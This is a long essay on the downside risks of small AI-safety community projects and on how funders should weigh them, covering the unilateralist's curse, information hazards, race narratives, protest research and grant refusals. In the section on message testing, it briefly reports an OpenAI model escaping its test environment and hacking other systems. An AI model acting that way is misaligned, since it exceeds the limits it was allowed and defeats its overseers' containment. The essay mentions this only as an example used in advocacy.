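Its first long-term resident, who was studying machine learning independently and had never applied for a grant, thought the worry was excessive. The resident wrote that even a project with some downside risk probably had positive expected value, simply because someone in effective altruism thought it was a good idea. Another commenter replied that the unilateralist's curse is a reason to distrust this sort of argument. The resident answered that the curse concerns projects that many people oppose and one person supports,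 and that a randomly chosen project is unlikely to be one of those.

That seems right as a claim about frequency. Most projects at such a hotel would be private study or small pieces of research that hardly anyone else has considered and that affect few people if they fail. But the curse can apply even when nobody openly opposes a project. Other people may have thought about it for five minutes, decided it was a bad idea and never mentioned it to anyone.

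The resident's earlier claim is weaker. Founders of both good and bad projects believe in them, so a founder's belief is little evidence that a project is good. People also tend to overrate their own ideas, a point made in the digital minds essay. This is a reason to look at the project itself, whether or not anyone else could have started it.

The other commenter also made a mistake, supposing that the curse depends on people underestimating harms more than benefits. In the model, the curse arises without that bias.

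The resident defended the hotel with the example of meeting a stranger in a loud bar who describes a project you can't hear over the music. You can tell the stranger to drop the project, which will work but will put them off effective altruism, or you can say nothing. The resident would say nothing, because a project you know nothing about is as likely to help the world as to harm it, like thousands of other small disturbances every day.

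The commenter's answer depended on how much power the stranger had. The stranger should go ahead unless the project could have large consequences before anyone else could step in. The commenter was more pessimistic than the resident about projects in general, and expected the typical idea for improving the world to be bad. But the commenter still thought people should usually try their ideas, because others can normally stop the ones that go wrong.

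By the end, they disagreed less than it had first seemed. The commenter thought the hotel gave its residents too little power for the curse to matter much. The commenter wanted people to discourage, as a general rule, only high-impact actions that a small minority can take without others' support, such as those that risk the field's reputation or spread dangerous information. The resident accepted that the first political protest for AI regulation might do more harm than a thoughtful policy project could prevent, and suggested that public relations work should involve the major organisations.

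Another participant doubted that the hotel's manager could identify bad projects by interviewing people, and preferred a ban on irreversible projects. That ban would allow the reading group and exclude the sensitive idea without requiring an estimate of anyone's error. People would still argue about the briefings, and probably about the campaign.

### When nobody else has done it

The last question on the list, whether others have considered the project and declined, is the hardest for a founder to answer. The 2022 introduction tells people to find out why nobody has acted. It says somebody else has probably had the idea, and that those who held back probably know something the founder doesn't.

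One of its examples is "yelling" from the mountaintops that AI will kill everyone. Almost anyone could do this. The introduction says that people in effective altruism had thought of it and largely decided against it, because it would make them look weird and wouldn't clearly help make AI safe. Another example is paying top mathematicians and machine learning researchers to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Many people had thought of that too, and some may have tried it but kept their offers quiet for reputational reasons.

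The two examples support the advice to different degrees. A public warning is an obvious idea and easy to give, so if nobody gives one, people have probably considered it and decided against it. An offer of money to a famous mathematician is private, so a founder who has heard of no such offers can't conclude that nobody has made them. Even a real consensus can go out of date, and funders now pay for some public warnings, including the TikTok channel that three Manifund regrantors supported.

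When nobody has started a community project, there is usually an ordinary explanation. The people who could do it may never have thought of it, or they may like the idea but have no time. Starting something takes effort, so a project that everyone considers mildly worthwhile can go undone for years. According to the paper's own introduction, others may not have thought about the idea much, or may think their skills are more useful elsewhere.

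A small extension of the earlier example, with seven people whose impressions are right 75 percent of the time, shows how much these explanations matter. When one person liked the project and the other six did nothing, the odds were 243 to 1 that it was bad. Those odds depended on knowing that all six had considered the project and would have acted if they had liked it.

Now let *a* be the chance that any one of the others noticed the idea and had time to act on it. If the project is good, that person stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75*a*, and if it is bad, with probability 1 − 0.25*a*. Each silence therefore multiplies the odds that the project is bad by

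(1 − 0.25*a*) / (1 − 0.75*a*).

If *a* is 50 percent, each silence multiplies the odds that the project is bad by 1.4. Six silences then outweigh the founder's favourable impression, and the odds are about 2.5 to 1 that the project is bad. If *a* is 10 percent, each silence multiplies the odds by only 1.05, and the odds are about 2.2 to 1 that the project is good. The odds are even when *a* is 31 percent. The seven scientists in the HIV example should act on a favourable impression with the same probability, because a colleague's silence is equally weak evidence whether they were too busy to act or left the decision to chance.

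Nobody knows *a* for a real project, but a founder can often tell whether it is closer to 10 percent or 90 percent. It is high for projects that take little effort, are well known and are within many people's reach, such as posting a provocative open letter. It is low for briefing staff in a country that few people in the field think about, or for running a course that would take someone a year.

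Silence is also weaker evidence when people copy each other. The discussion around *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* includes an example in which 90 percent of a population follow one religion and take their opinion on some question from the same guru. A naive count would show an overwhelming majority for the guru's view, though it reflects only one person's thinking. Similarly, if six people avoid policy work because one respected researcher advised them to, the founder should count that as one unfavourable judgement. In the example with 75 percent accuracy, that judgement would cancel the founder's own impression and leave the odds even.

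So asking people directly is worthwhile. Hearing one person say "I looked into this and decided against it" triples the odds that the project is bad, a bigger increase than six people's silence produces when *a* is 10 percent. The digital minds essay suggests asking whether others have had the idea and, if so, why they haven't acted on it. It recommends putting these questions to oneself, to people with the same goals, or to an AI model that doesn't flatter.

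Sometimes people can't explain their reasons because doing so would be dangerous. The 2022 introduction suggests trusting their judgement in that case. This is sensible when they say they have a reason they can't share, but assuming a secret reason whenever people have said nothing would be far too cautious.

The graduate with the briefings could start by calling the retired clerk. If the clerk says "I never had the time," that would be mildly encouraging, and the call might even lead to an introduction to the right office. If the clerk says that the staff sat through a bad presentation on AI two years ago and still joke about it, the graduate has learned something that reasoning about silence would not have revealed.

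## How a small project can set back the whole field

If the legislative staff do still joke about a bad presentation on AI, one afternoon's work is still harming the field two years later. A small project has little money and few people, so it can seldom do much harm directly. Its larger effects come through its audience. People who found it embarrassing may refuse to meet anyone else from the field. They may also pick up a dangerous idea the project never meant to promote, or pass on a garbled version of a good one.

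80,000 Hours calls the fields where this is most likely "fragile". Such a field has no established reputation or direction, gets poor feedback on whether its work is succeeding, and lacks an expert consensus, so outsiders judge it by the people they meet. It may also have opponents who can use one group's mistake against everyone in it, or hold information that is dangerous to spread. A field that is already doing unexpectedly well is also fragile, because a random shock is more likely to make things worse than better.

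The worry was common enough by 2018 that Dalton and Vollmer (2018) gave a conference talk about it, *How to avoid accidentally having a negative impact with your project*. AI safety has since become more established, at least in London, where the government has an institute that tests advanced models, and in Brussels, which has an AI law. But the field can still be unknown in other capitals, and the staff whom the graduate wants to brief would have almost nothing besides that briefing to judge it by.

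### A bad first meeting

80,000 Hours illustrates "poisoning the well" with a fundraiser who pitches a new idea for improving the world to every millionaire who might like it. The fundraiser hasn't thought through the objections and keeps coming across as naive. The millionaires say no and become less likely to meet the next person with a similar plan.

For the harm to spread beyond the fundraiser, donors must see that person as typical of the whole field and have too little other contact with it to correct the impression. The donors must also be so few that later fundraisers can't try someone else, and a better fundraiser must have been on the way. These conditions fit millionaires interested in a brand-new cause fairly well, but not undergraduates at a dull talk, since a few thousand new students arrive every autumn.

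A small project can set back the field without making a mistake. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) describes a "signaling hazard" in subjects that attract crackpots. Working on such a subject looks flaky, so some able researchers avoid it, and others retreat into heavy formalism and expensive equipment, which crackpots find harder to imitate. In AI safety, each eccentric group would slightly increase the reputational risk to a respectable professor of taking the subject seriously.

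Merely mediocre work can have a similar effect. 80,000 Hours points out that people judge a category by its typical member, so a CV with five papers in top journals can look better than one that lists the same five and ten more that nobody would publish. Promising students who meet a field through its weaker papers may go elsewhere. This argument is uncomfortable for anyone who funds beginners, because most first attempts are mediocre and many are public. 80,000 Hours warns against taking it too far, because perfectionism also has downsides.

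First impressions last partly because most people who hear about a group never look into it again. Journalists draw on earlier coverage, and a group's early statements attract members who agree with them, which makes the statements harder to drop. 80,000 Hours learned this from its campaign for "earning to give", taking a well-paid job, often in finance, in order to donate much of the salary. The organisation thought this was a good option but wasn't sure it was the best, and it took the easy publicity anyway. It has since said several times that most people should not earn to give, but many people still believe this is its top recommendation.

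That is good evidence that a small organisation can set the public image of a much larger movement. It is harder to tell whether the result was harmful, because the publicity also brought people into the movement.

The collapse of FTX did more obvious damage. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said that he was earning to give, and prosecutors charged him with fraud in December 2022. 80,000 Hours calls this a huge setback for the reputation of every cause he had associated himself with. But FTX was enormous and famous. In the same guide, 80,000 Hours says that bigger and better-known failures do more damage, and that few people will notice when an obscure project fails, unless it fails in an entertaining way. Obscurity therefore protects the field from most community projects, but not from one that meets privately with the six people who matter.

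### Intentional Insights

Intentional Insights is the example people in effective altruism usually give of a small project that did harm. The organisation promoted effective altruism and rational thinking to a general audience. In 2016 Jeff Kaufman, a member of the movement, published a long critique of its misleading self-promotion, with contributions from many others.

People still disagree about the damage. In one online exchange, a sceptic argued that the community had recognised the problem and handled it well, and that almost no harm resulted. Someone replied that the critique alone had probably taken several weeks of senior people's time, and that several organisations had presumably held long internal discussions. The movement was short of senior people, so other important work had to wait.

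Both sides could be right, because they were describing different harms. The reply would hold even if no donor, journalist or official had stopped listening to effective altruists, so the case is weak evidence for poisoning the well. It is better evidence that a troublesome project can take up the time of people uninvolved in it. That loss is real but limited. If the clean-up took six weeks of work at $4,000 a week, it cost $24,000, which is close to what the graduate is asking for and far less than the $1 million that the poisoned well would cost in the same example.

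Better examples may be scarce because harmful small projects are rare, or because people are unwilling to discuss them. One participant in the exchange thought there were quite a few more cases but preferred not to criticise well-meaning projects in public. Another could have listed about ten risky projects or actions, but expected the list to cause more controversy than good. This reticence is kind, but it means outsiders cannot check such claims. The harm is also hard to see, because a donor who turns down a meeting seldom explains that someone else put them off the subject years earlier.

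The duration of the harm matters nearly as much as its probability. The $1 million figure assumed that the staff would stop listening for good. If staff turnover restored half of that value, the cost would be $500,000, and the graduate's grant would break even at an 8 percent chance of alienating the staff instead of 4 percent. A funder might find it easier to learn how long legislative staff stay in their posts than to estimate the chance of a bad meeting.

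### Warnings that help the wrong people

A competent project that its audience likes can still do harm by creating an information hazard. Bostrom separates specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from general ideas, which can be dangerous without any details. Learning that a fission bomb is possible may be all the help a capable team needs to build one. He also describes an attention hazard, in which the harm comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. Someone who wants to cause harm has many possible methods to search through, and a prominent warning about the most harmful ones shortens the search.

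Few community projects hold dangerous data, but any of them can draw attention to a danger. 80,000 Hours imagines a newcomer who learns that a new technology could be used as a weapon and wants to raise public awareness to pressure policymakers to prepare. The publicity might lead to countermeasures, but it might also reach someone who wants the weapon.

A warning causes this harm only if it reaches someone who has the intention and ability to use it, would not have had the idea anyway, and acts before defenders do. A general statement that AI could help hackers now gives almost no one a new idea, because newspapers print it constantly. A video that explains how to defeat a particular safeguard could meet all of these conditions. So the risk depends much more on how specific the material is than on how alarming it sounds.

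Bostrom notes that trying to conceal an idea can also be dangerous, because an adversary who discovers the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A funder who circulates an anxious memo about a topic nobody should mention may also create an attention hazard.

### AI as a prize

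People who argue for AI safety usually claim first that AI will become extraordinarily powerful, and then that this power could be dangerous. A listener can accept the first claim and conclude that their own country must build such AI before its rivals do.

Suppose the graduate tells the staff that advanced AI could give whoever controls it a decisive economic and military advantage. The staff work for politicians who worry about the national interest, so they remember the advantage. They recommend subsidies and light regulation. A rival government notices and does the same, and both governments now have a reason to treat safety rules as a handicap. This outcome requires an audience with some power over policy, a message that stresses advantage, and a rival who is watching.

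Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, observed that race language was spreading in discussions of both military and civilian AI. They also thought it reflected real changes in strategy, as companies competed for a limited number of researchers and states such as China announced ambitions for global leadership. Later writers have stressed that talk of a race can start one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the race narrative spreads. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the stronger view that the race between the United States and China began as "a fiction", and that the real race is between mostly American companies.

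Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea of an AI race with China spread. American officials and defence companies took notice in 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models set up a website where they argued that the bill would let China take the lead.

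*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for citing national security as a reason to go without rules. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style regulation.

People worried about catastrophic risk also played a part in this. According to Transformer, a few officials did the key work on the 2022 American controls on chip exports to China, among them Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute. Two think tanks that appear to have influenced the government, CSET and RAND, had received money from Coefficient Giving. Some officials came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks) was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. This belief supported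 a policy of preventing China from getting it first.

It is hard to say whether the safety field's ideas did harm here. Supporters of export controls can argue that slowing a rival gives more time for caution at home. Companies also had many commercial reasons to talk about China, and would probably have done so even if nobody had studied existential risk. The article presents one side of an argument, since its author is co-writing a paper on how the tech industry has used the race story. But the article discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so its author has no obvious reason to exaggerate that funder's role.

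The best evidence of harm to cooperation is an anecdote from Shanghai in the summer of 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the first line of the new American AI plan, which announced a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. But the damage was not permanent. Transformer noted in May that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, and Axios reported in September that they had agreed to hold them.

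Most of these actors are far larger than a community project. Companies bought newspaper advertisements, and a political fund raised more than $100 million. A student's video with the same message would have almost no effect in Washington, where people have already heard it. It might matter more to an audience that has not yet decided what kind of problem AI is.

Skill makes this sort of harm worse. A persuasive presenter can leave officials eager to win an AI race, while an awkward one is likely to embarrass the field. A funder who asks only whether the team is capable will therefore miss the danger, and may even favor the projects that pose more of it.

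### Ideas that lose their qualifications

A project can also spread an idea accurately but lose control of how the next person interprets it. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017), written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, compares this to the children's game of whispering a message down a line. Fidelity is how much of the original message survives. A written note would survive the game better than a whisper, and a forwarded email would survive intact.

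In effective altruism, the audience usually hears the words correctly but isn't given the reasoning behind them. Vaughan judges a method of communication by how many ideas it can cover, how deeply it can treat them, how much feedback the speaker gets, and whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds. A long private conversation does well on all four, while a political quarrel on Twitter fails on each.

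His main example is again earning to give. The full idea includes questions such as who would otherwise have held the job and what skills the donor gains from it. One supporter published a fifteen-page philosophy paper on it and another wrote a hundred-page thesis, but far more people saw newspaper headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

A small project could do lasting harm by making an idea better known without making it more attractive. Owen Cotton-Barratt's awareness/inclination model, listed among the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building*, sorts people by how much they know about a set of ideas and how favourably they feel, or would feel, towards them. In this model, such publicity can win some supporters quickly while reducing the number who could ever join.

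How much the lower ceiling matters depends on the size of the audience. In a legislature with 60 relevant staff, a careful programme that briefed 20 of them a year and interested one in three would have 20 allies after three years. If a hasty seminar for all 60 had already gained one ally and put off 30 others, the careful programme could reach only about half the staff and would end with around 10. But if a newspaper article put off half a million people in a country of 50 million, a course with 20 places a year would still fill every place. The model therefore gives a strong reason for caution with small, closed audiences, but a rather weak one for most mass media.

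Vaughan also worried that ideas might gradually weaken until they differed little from ordinary opinion. A "high-impact" cause, for example, might come to mean any cause with some evidence behind it. He wasn't sure this was a serious problem. In AI safety, the equivalent would be the public supporting "safe AI" but taking the term to mean chatbots that don't swear.

Translation makes misrepresentation more likely, since the translator has to choose words before anyone knows which ones will cause trouble. Transformer gives an example from Chinese, in which the usual term for artificial general intelligence is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The Chinese term suggests wide usefulness and is much less dramatic than the English. Using it to translate an English essay about the dangers of "AGI" might puzzle readers who took the essay to be about useful software.

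People in effective altruism have argued against rushing translations of introductory material, for much the same reasons. 80,000 Hours says that terms are hard to change once people know them, and that it would struggle to abandon even the term "effective altruism". An enthusiastic volunteer's first translation could settle the vocabulary for a whole country. But without any translation, readers have only what local journalists have written, which may be worse.

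The Centre for Effective Altruism acted on the Fidelity Model by becoming sceptical of mass media and preferring methods such as conferences. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, written by someone who has trained more than 500 activists to use social media, broadly supports the model but argues that effective altruists misapply it.

Vaughan supports his case with headlines and an analogy, but he doesn't measure what readers of those articles came to believe or how many later refused to engage with the movement. Misunderstandings also differ in how much harm they do. A reader who takes effective giving to mean "choose charities that have good evidence" has missed a great deal but will probably still give more sensibly. It is worse for legislative staff to think AI safety means "build it before our neighbours do" than to know nothing about it.

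### Do frightening messages backfire?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a common complaint about the field, that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group saw none.

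Headlines about catastrophic AI risks raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both studies that used that scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, concern about AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points. Whichever headlines people had seen, they considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

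One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second study, people who saw the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. An attempt to replicate it in the third and largest study found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The distraction effect is therefore probably small if it exists at all, though reading a few headlines once can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

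A message can also fail without doing harm. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger with their own lives. Their tests of messages on 1,063 people supported starting with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations, so they have practical experience but may prefer messages that mobilise people.

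Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reached a compatible conclusion. In July and August 2026 the consultancy played messages to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The message that worked with all of them began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to measure an effect precisely, but these participants did not reject the subject of catastrophe when it came last.

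These results make it less likely that an amateur video about extinction would turn the public against AI safety or against people who work on other harms of AI. They suggest that such a video would most likely have very little effect.

### Do extreme groups discredit moderate ones?

Protests are the community projects most likely to attract attention out of proportion to their size. *Go Mobilize*, a study of European protests against genetically modified food in the 1990s, draws lessons for campaigns to pause AI and notes that small AI protests have attracted a lot of coverage. In early December 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported on a 22-year-old on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco.

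Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, fears that a popular movement would associate reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Violence makes this fear more pressing. After someone tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, San Francisco's district attorney urged the country to reflect on the "incendiary rhetoric" used about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Two protest groups then faced questions about the attack (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*), so outsiders do connect activist groups with an individual's crime. News reports can't establish whether those outsiders also trusted AI safety researchers less afterwards.

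Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It could make the moderates look extreme by association or reasonable by contrast. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate.

In the first experiment, participants read about an animal rights group with either moderate or radical aims, which used either peaceful marches or radical tactics such as blocking traffic, dousing delivery trucks in blood and entrails, and in some cases advocating violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The second experiment repeated the design with climate groups. The scores below are for the second group in each experiment.

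| View of the moderate group | Animal rights, other group peaceful | Animal rights, other group radical | Climate, other group peaceful | Climate, other group radical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its tactics seem radical | 2.28 | 2.15 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Identification with it | 4.09 | 4.44 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Support for it | 5.01 | 5.25 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it | Not measured | Not measured | 48.9 | 53.1 |

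When one group used radical tactics, the more moderate group looked better on every measure. Support for the moderates rose by a small amount, 0.14 standard deviations, in both experiments. If you picked one reader of each version at random, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly about 54 percent of the time. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group fell by 0.95 points, four times what the moderates gained.

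The gain came mainly from tactics, and it may disappear when a group's demands are also extreme. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points when the group using them had moderate aims, but by only 0.05 points when it wanted to end all use of animals. This difference could be due to chance, but it would matter if real, because a group that blocks the doors of an AI company often wants to stop the technology altogether.

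Simpson and colleagues also warn that their design favours contrast, because participants read about the two groups one after the other, as separate organisations. With a longer gap, participants might have confused the groups and held the radicals' behaviour against both. The legislative staff's situation is much closer to this, since they would have met one person from AI safety two years ago and would struggle to say which organisation that person came from.

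In experiments reported in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), extreme climate protests reduced support for the group responsible. But they also made participants more concerned about climate change, and more willing to act on it, than moderate protests did.

In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt used real news coverage instead of invented groups. The project collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protests over two years, drew 100 at random with extra weight for widely read ones, and showed them to a fairly representative sample of the British public. In the preliminary results, the effects on environmental attitudes were mixed but mostly positive. An earlier study, *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss*, used three YouGov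 surveys of about 2,000 people each and found that public support for climate policy had held up.

Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive animal rights protests may, in the short term, worsen people's attitudes to animals as well as to protesters. The group's other research suggests that this backlash doesn't last. In 2023 activists from Animal Rising ran onto the track and delayed the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race. Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* reports that the disruption brought Animal Rising new members and donations.

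AI protests probably resemble climate protests more than protests about meat. A protest about animals asks most of the audience to change what they eat, whereas most Americans already feel pessimistic about AI, according to polls cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer, and British people say in surveys that regulation would make them more comfortable. If so, a clumsy protest is unlikely to turn the public against the cause. But violent acts can bring down a whole movement, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer, although she thinks a radical flank can help one.

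### A few listeners instead of thousands

Public opinion experiments measure averages over large groups, but a small project's effect may depend on very few people. Suppose a bad video lowers support by two standard deviations among 5 percent of its viewers. The average falls by 0.1 standard deviations, and if slightly warmer feelings among the other 95 percent cancelled that out, a pollster would find no harm. But if the 5 percent included the relevant minister's only technology adviser, the field would have lost a great deal.

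The experiments also measure what people say about a cause just after reading about it, whereas the effects of poisoning the well appear months later, when a busy official decides whether to answer an email. That official has met someone in person, has a professional reputation to protect, and may hear colleagues joke about the meeting for years. None of this makes the official more forgiving than a survey participant, and some of it probably makes the official less forgiving.

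So a funder has fairly good reasons to worry less about embarrassing leaflets, amateur videos and peaceful protests than people in the field often do. The studies are much less reassuring about a first approach to a small expert audience, and they don't cover the publication of dangerous details.

The United States Congress is probably too small for an experiment to measure the harm from a poor briefing directly. In such an experiment, a beginner would brief some randomly chosen legislative offices and not others, and six months later a different organisation would ask all of them for a meeting. Suppose 40 percent of the unbriefed offices agree, and each briefing has a 5 percent chance of making an office refuse to meet anyone from the field. The briefed offices would then agree 38 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level,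 the experiment would need about 9,300 offices in each group, but Congress has only 535 voting members.

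## What it means that other funders said no

Nobody is going to run that experiment, so a funder who worries about the graduate's briefings needs other evidence. Other funders' past decisions are one source that takes little effort to get. Suppose the graduate applies to a donor who started giving money away last month. The new donor likes the application and would happily pay the $20,000, but several established funders could already have paid it and none has.

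Here the unilateralist's curse affects the people who fund projects rather than those who start them. The new donor's money makes a difference only if everyone else says no, because otherwise someone else would pay for the briefings. So, like the scientists with the airborne HIV paper, the donor should ask how good the project is likely to be given that nobody else wanted it. In that case, the donor's own enthusiasm is weaker evidence than it seems. Projects that reach a funder after others have refused them tend to be worse than they look, a problem known as adverse selection.

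### How much one refusal should count

In the simple model, a funder whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 approves 84 percent of projects worth +1 and 16 percent of projects worth −1. If this funder reviews 100 proposals, half of them good, it funds 42 good ones and 8 bad ones, and rejects 8 good ones and 42 bad ones. A new donor who knows that this funder rejected a proposal therefore starts with a 16 percent chance that it is good, rather than 50 percent, before reading it.

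Usually the donor knows only that a proposal has no money. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the established funder ever saw it. A good proposal is then still unfunded with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.58, and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.92. The chance that an unfunded proposal is good is

0.58 / (0.58 + 0.92) = 39 percent.

The new donor now reads the proposal, judges it as accurately as everyone else did, and likes it. If there were no other funders, the project would be 84 percent likely to be good. The table shows how far that probability falls when other funders could have paid for it.

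| Other funders | All refused, and the donor knows it | Each had a 50% chance of seeing it | Each had a 10% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 77% | 83% |
| Three | 3.5% | 57% | 81% |
| Six | 0.03% | 25% | 77% |

The 0.03 percent figure isn't credible because it depends on the six refusals being independent judgements. Funders' opinions overlap, and they sometimes copy each other's refusals. The right-hand column is more useful. If hardly anyone has come across a project, the donor can more or less trust the application.

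The calculations also depend on a funder approving most good projects, which few funders can afford to do. ACX Grants funded about 6 percent of its applications in 2025. For example, a very selective funder might approve 10 percent of good projects and 1 percent of bad ones. If a project has an even chance of being good, a refusal without reasons from this funder lowers that chance only to 48 percent, so it is almost worthless as evidence. An approval is strong evidence, because it raises the chance to 91 percent.

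Knowing why another funder said no can still be very useful. Astral Codex Ten told its 612 unsuccessful applicants that many of them had great ideas, and that it had turned some down because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, had a conflict of interest or had run out of money. None of these reasons should worry the next funder.

### What the Long-Term Future Fund had noticed

Other reasons for refusal should worry the next funder a good deal. In 2023 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund published a list of anonymised refusals, most of them from that fund, with some details switched and some cases merged. Other grantmakers or private donors later funded many of the refused projects.

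An academic wanted money for what the application called a new line of research on existential safety. None of the fund's managers knew the area, so one of them asked around and found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said the idea was common there. Another applicant proposed to re-examine AI safety from the viewpoint of a discipline the fund seldom hears from. An acquaintance in roughly that discipline said the applicant's published work lacked rigour by the discipline's ordinary standards. A third application was full of buzzwords and had endorsements from people in the community. The managers read it carefully and discussed it, but couldn't tell how the work differed from research that makes AI more capable.

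All of these could have impressed a new donor reading alone. The fund needed hours of work, and in two cases the right acquaintance, to find the problem.

Some refusals depended on the fund's own history with the applicant. One person had received a research grant, produced no results, not even negative ones, and given no explanation. Others had produced results too mediocre to justify a second grant, which was perhaps the most common reason on the list. Both are good reasons to refuse a grant, but they have little to do with downside risk.

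Two cases are more relevant. In the first, another funder had already rejected the application. The manager asked why and heard about serious problems with the project leader's professional competence, which could have done damage because the field was sensitive. In the second, a colleague had heard rumours about an applicant. The manager investigated and was then unwilling to recommend the grant, for the kind of reason that includes plagiarism, faked data, broken contracts and harm to colleagues.

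Some donors hadn't checked with the fund at all. Several told another of its managers that they had paid for a project because they were confident the fund would approve it, and they could pay faster. When the manager looked into these grants, it turned out that the fund had already rejected some of the projects, and the manager doubted that certain others would have met its standard. These donors had treated the approval they expected as evidence, and they could have learned by emailing the fund that it had given no such approval.

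In another case, the manager noticed "a few yellow flags" in an applicant's history and tried to look further, but soon learned that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. The manager later followed up and was reasonably sure that nothing had gone wrong. The manager thought this showed that too much caution can do more harm than good.

It is also the only case on the list for which the manager reports how the project turned out. Tracing the other refused projects that found money elsewhere would be a good test of the fund's judgement. Until someone does that, the list shows that funders often know things an outsider doesn't, but gives little evidence of how often that knowledge predicts harm.

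The manager chose the cases partly for their bearing on downside risk, but most refusals happen because the fund didn't expect the results to justify the cost. If an established funder refused the graduate because $20,000 seemed too much for a 15 percent chance of success, a richer or more optimistic donor can reasonably disagree. But if it refused because the graduate had already quarrelled with an official, the donor should probably refuse too.

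### Why funders keep their reasons private

The list had to be anonymous because funders rarely publish such information. The manager explained that some of it comes in confidence, that writing up each refusal takes time, and that a funder who publicly attacks a small applicant looks like a bully. The managers also regarded their choices as highly subjective and didn't want others to treat them as settled facts. Promising people might not apply if a failed application could lead to public criticism.

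When an unfunded proposal reaches a new donor, other funders may never have seen it, or they may have refused it for good reasons, bad reasons, or reasons that don't matter to this donor. Often the donor doesn't think to ask which, and the applicant doesn't volunteer the answer.

An organiser of a platform for public funding applications disagreed with the manager about the harm to applicants. Most people this organiser had spoken to wanted criticism, because funders rarely give any when they refuse. A public note saying that a fund couldn't find an expert to assess a project would even help the applicant, since other funders might otherwise suspect something worse. That seems right for this kind of refusal, but it is much less convincing for a suspicion of faked data, which could ruin someone if wrong.

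*Issues with centralised grantmaking* instead complains that a refusal seldom stops a risky project, because someone with a few connections in a fashionable subject like AI will probably find a rich person to fund it. The post therefore recommends that funders tell applicants openly when they think a project might do net harm. The graduate could then change the plan, or would at least know what to ask the retired clerk about. After a two-line rejection, the graduate will most likely send the same proposal to the next funder on the list.

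Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. Several of them have probably seen any well-known project, so a donor who hears that such a project is short of money should lean towards the middle column of the table rather than the right-hand one.

But the newest donors are the least likely to know whom to call. Manifund reports that people generally expect a lot of money from Anthropic and OpenAI to flow into AI safety soon, and it wants lab employees who have become rich to fund part of their own regranting budgets. These employees may know the technical work very well but know nothing about personal friction in the field in 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund has also closed, and its managers have presumably taken some knowledge of old applications with them.

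### How much do funders' judgements agree?

A refusal is informative only if the person refusing has some skill at judging projects. Alexander gave figures relevant to this in *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* (2022), written after his first round of ACX Grants. He had raised $1.5 million, received 656 applications, and been told to answer them within a month or two. In *Impact Markets*, an essay from later that year, he says he could fund only 38.

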